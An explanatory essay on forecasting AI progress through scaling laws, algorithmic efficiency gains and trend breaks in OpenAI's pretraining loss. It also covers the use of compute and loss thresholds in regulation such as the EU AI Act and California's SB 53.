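
GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but also the lowest index score and the shortest effective length. GPT-4o has about the same loss as o3 but scores only 127 on the index, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

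The reasoning models also use more compute when answering. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a short answer can take many times more compute than writing the answer alone. A law in N and D has no term for this compute or for reinforcement learning, so a forecaster has to predict them separately.

### Algorithmic progress

Better architectures, training algorithms and data also let developers reach the same performance with less training compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) puts scores from many benchmarks on a single scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

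Such gains shift a fitted scaling law. If developers always choose the best split between parameters and tokens, the Chinchilla law becomes

L = E + K/C^γ,

where K is a constant and γ = αβ/(α + β), or about 0.18 with the corrected constants. If methods become g times as efficient each year, then after t years

L = E + K/(g^t × C)^γ.

On a logarithmic plot of excess loss against compute, the line moves down but keeps its slope. With g = 6, the excess loss at a given compute budget falls in a year to 6^(−0.18), or 72%, of its former value. At the compute budget DeepMind used for Gopher, the predicted loss would fall from 1.97 to 1.93 nats. These figures are only illustrative, because Ho and colleagues estimated the sixfold gain from benchmark scores instead of loss. If the whole gain came from better text, with each new token worth six old ones, the data constant B would fall by about half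 and the other constants would stay the same.

Algorithmic progress also brings forecast dates forward. If compute grows threefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold, effective compute grows 18-fold a year, and a 100-fold increase takes 1.6 years. The same increase would take 4.2 years from compute growth alone, or 2.1 years if efficiency grew only threefold a year.

Some improvements also change the slope. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as a standard model at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the advantage grows steadily in between, γ rises from 0.18 to about 0.20. A developer who tested the design only in small runs could reject it because the gain looked too small.

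Anthropic's disclosures suggest that algorithmic progress has recently mattered more than larger training runs. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. He also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. Many took far less, according to Sam McCandlish, another author of the 2020 paper, whom 机器之心 cites in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Meta had already used 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. With unchanged methods, increasing that to 10²⁶ would lower the excess loss by only about 17%.

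However, a forecaster can't assume that efficiency will keep improving at the same rate. Better methods come from experiments, which need compute of their own. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Doubling the research compute then speeds up progress by 37% with the same researchers. AI systems also do a growing share of the research. In November 2026, AP (2026) reported that an independent analysis by the research organisation METR had found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for the growth in research compute. The two explanations lead to different forecasts if the supply of chips tightens.

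### When a trend breaks

A steady trend can change abruptly, as the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss did in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

A forecast depends heavily on the choice of slope. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

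Even if we could correctly predict when a model will reach a given loss, we would not know which abilities it would have at that point. In a post reproduced in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

The steep slope may be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the fall reflects catching up, and extrapolating it would give dates that are too early. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

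General capability scores had sped up earlier. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. The best score on this index rose by about 6 points a year before OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, and by 14 points a year afterward. If the older trend had continued from February 2025, the best score in June 2026 would have been about 144. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month, which the older trend would not have reached until 2029.

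Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which curves would have forecast such scores best. It fitted eight types of curve to the early data for each of four measures, predicted the later data, and repeated this with longer early periods. On three measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so we can't tell from these data how fast progress will be. The two-line forecast also benefits from hindsight, because nobody could have fitted the second line before reasoning models existed.

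The three measures that accelerated mainly cover mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a program can check the answers. The fourth, which gives models five attempts to write working code without tools, showed no acceleration. A forecaster should therefore be cautious about applying the faster trend to long documents, unless the task also has answers that are easy to check.

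### Compute thresholds in law

Some legislation uses training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting incidents, though it can argue that its model does not present such risks.

Developers can tell before training whether a model will cross a compute threshold, which is the main advantage of using one. At 15 trillion tokens, 6ND passes 10²⁵ operations at about 111 billion parameters. The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold. A test score would not be available that early, and a forecast of one could be badly wrong. Regulators can also check compute against records of chips and running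 time, without agreeing on which abilities are dangerous or how to test for them. Among models built with similar methods, those trained with more compute are generally more capable.

Training compute is a much weaker proxy for ability when models are trained by different methods. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the Act's threshold. DeepSeek built R1 from it with comparatively little extra training. In January 2025, R1 scored 140 on Epoch AI's index, while Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.6 times the threshold, scored 129. The Act counts operations spent on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but an operation in those stages can add far more ability than one in pretraining. The Act does not count compute used to answer users.

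As methods improve, a fixed threshold also corresponds to a higher level of ability. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls sixfold each year, performance that took 10²⁵ operations when the Act entered into force in August 2024 would take about 1.5 × 10²³ in December 2026. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover every model above a given level of ability, but may have to raise it as training runs grow if they want to cover only the most advanced models. The Commission can change the threshold, or designate a model below it on other grounds, including benchmark results and the size of the model's training data.

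Outsiders also have a harder time checking compute than a regulator who can see a developer's records. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so a journalist relying on such estimates could easily misjudge which Claude models the law covered.

Pachocki proposes a limit based partly on pretraining loss. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This limit would account for better pretraining methods, which a compute threshold misses. Developers could also forecast before a run whether it would cross the limit, since loss is the quantity scaling laws predict best.

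A limit on loss would still not cover reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that it could push developers to rely more on that stage, which may be riskier. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that developers could also manipulate the measure, since a very capable model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as one part of a broader set of limits, preferably with independent auditors and with restrictions on algorithmic progress, without which developers could store up better methods and use them all at once when the limit was lifted.
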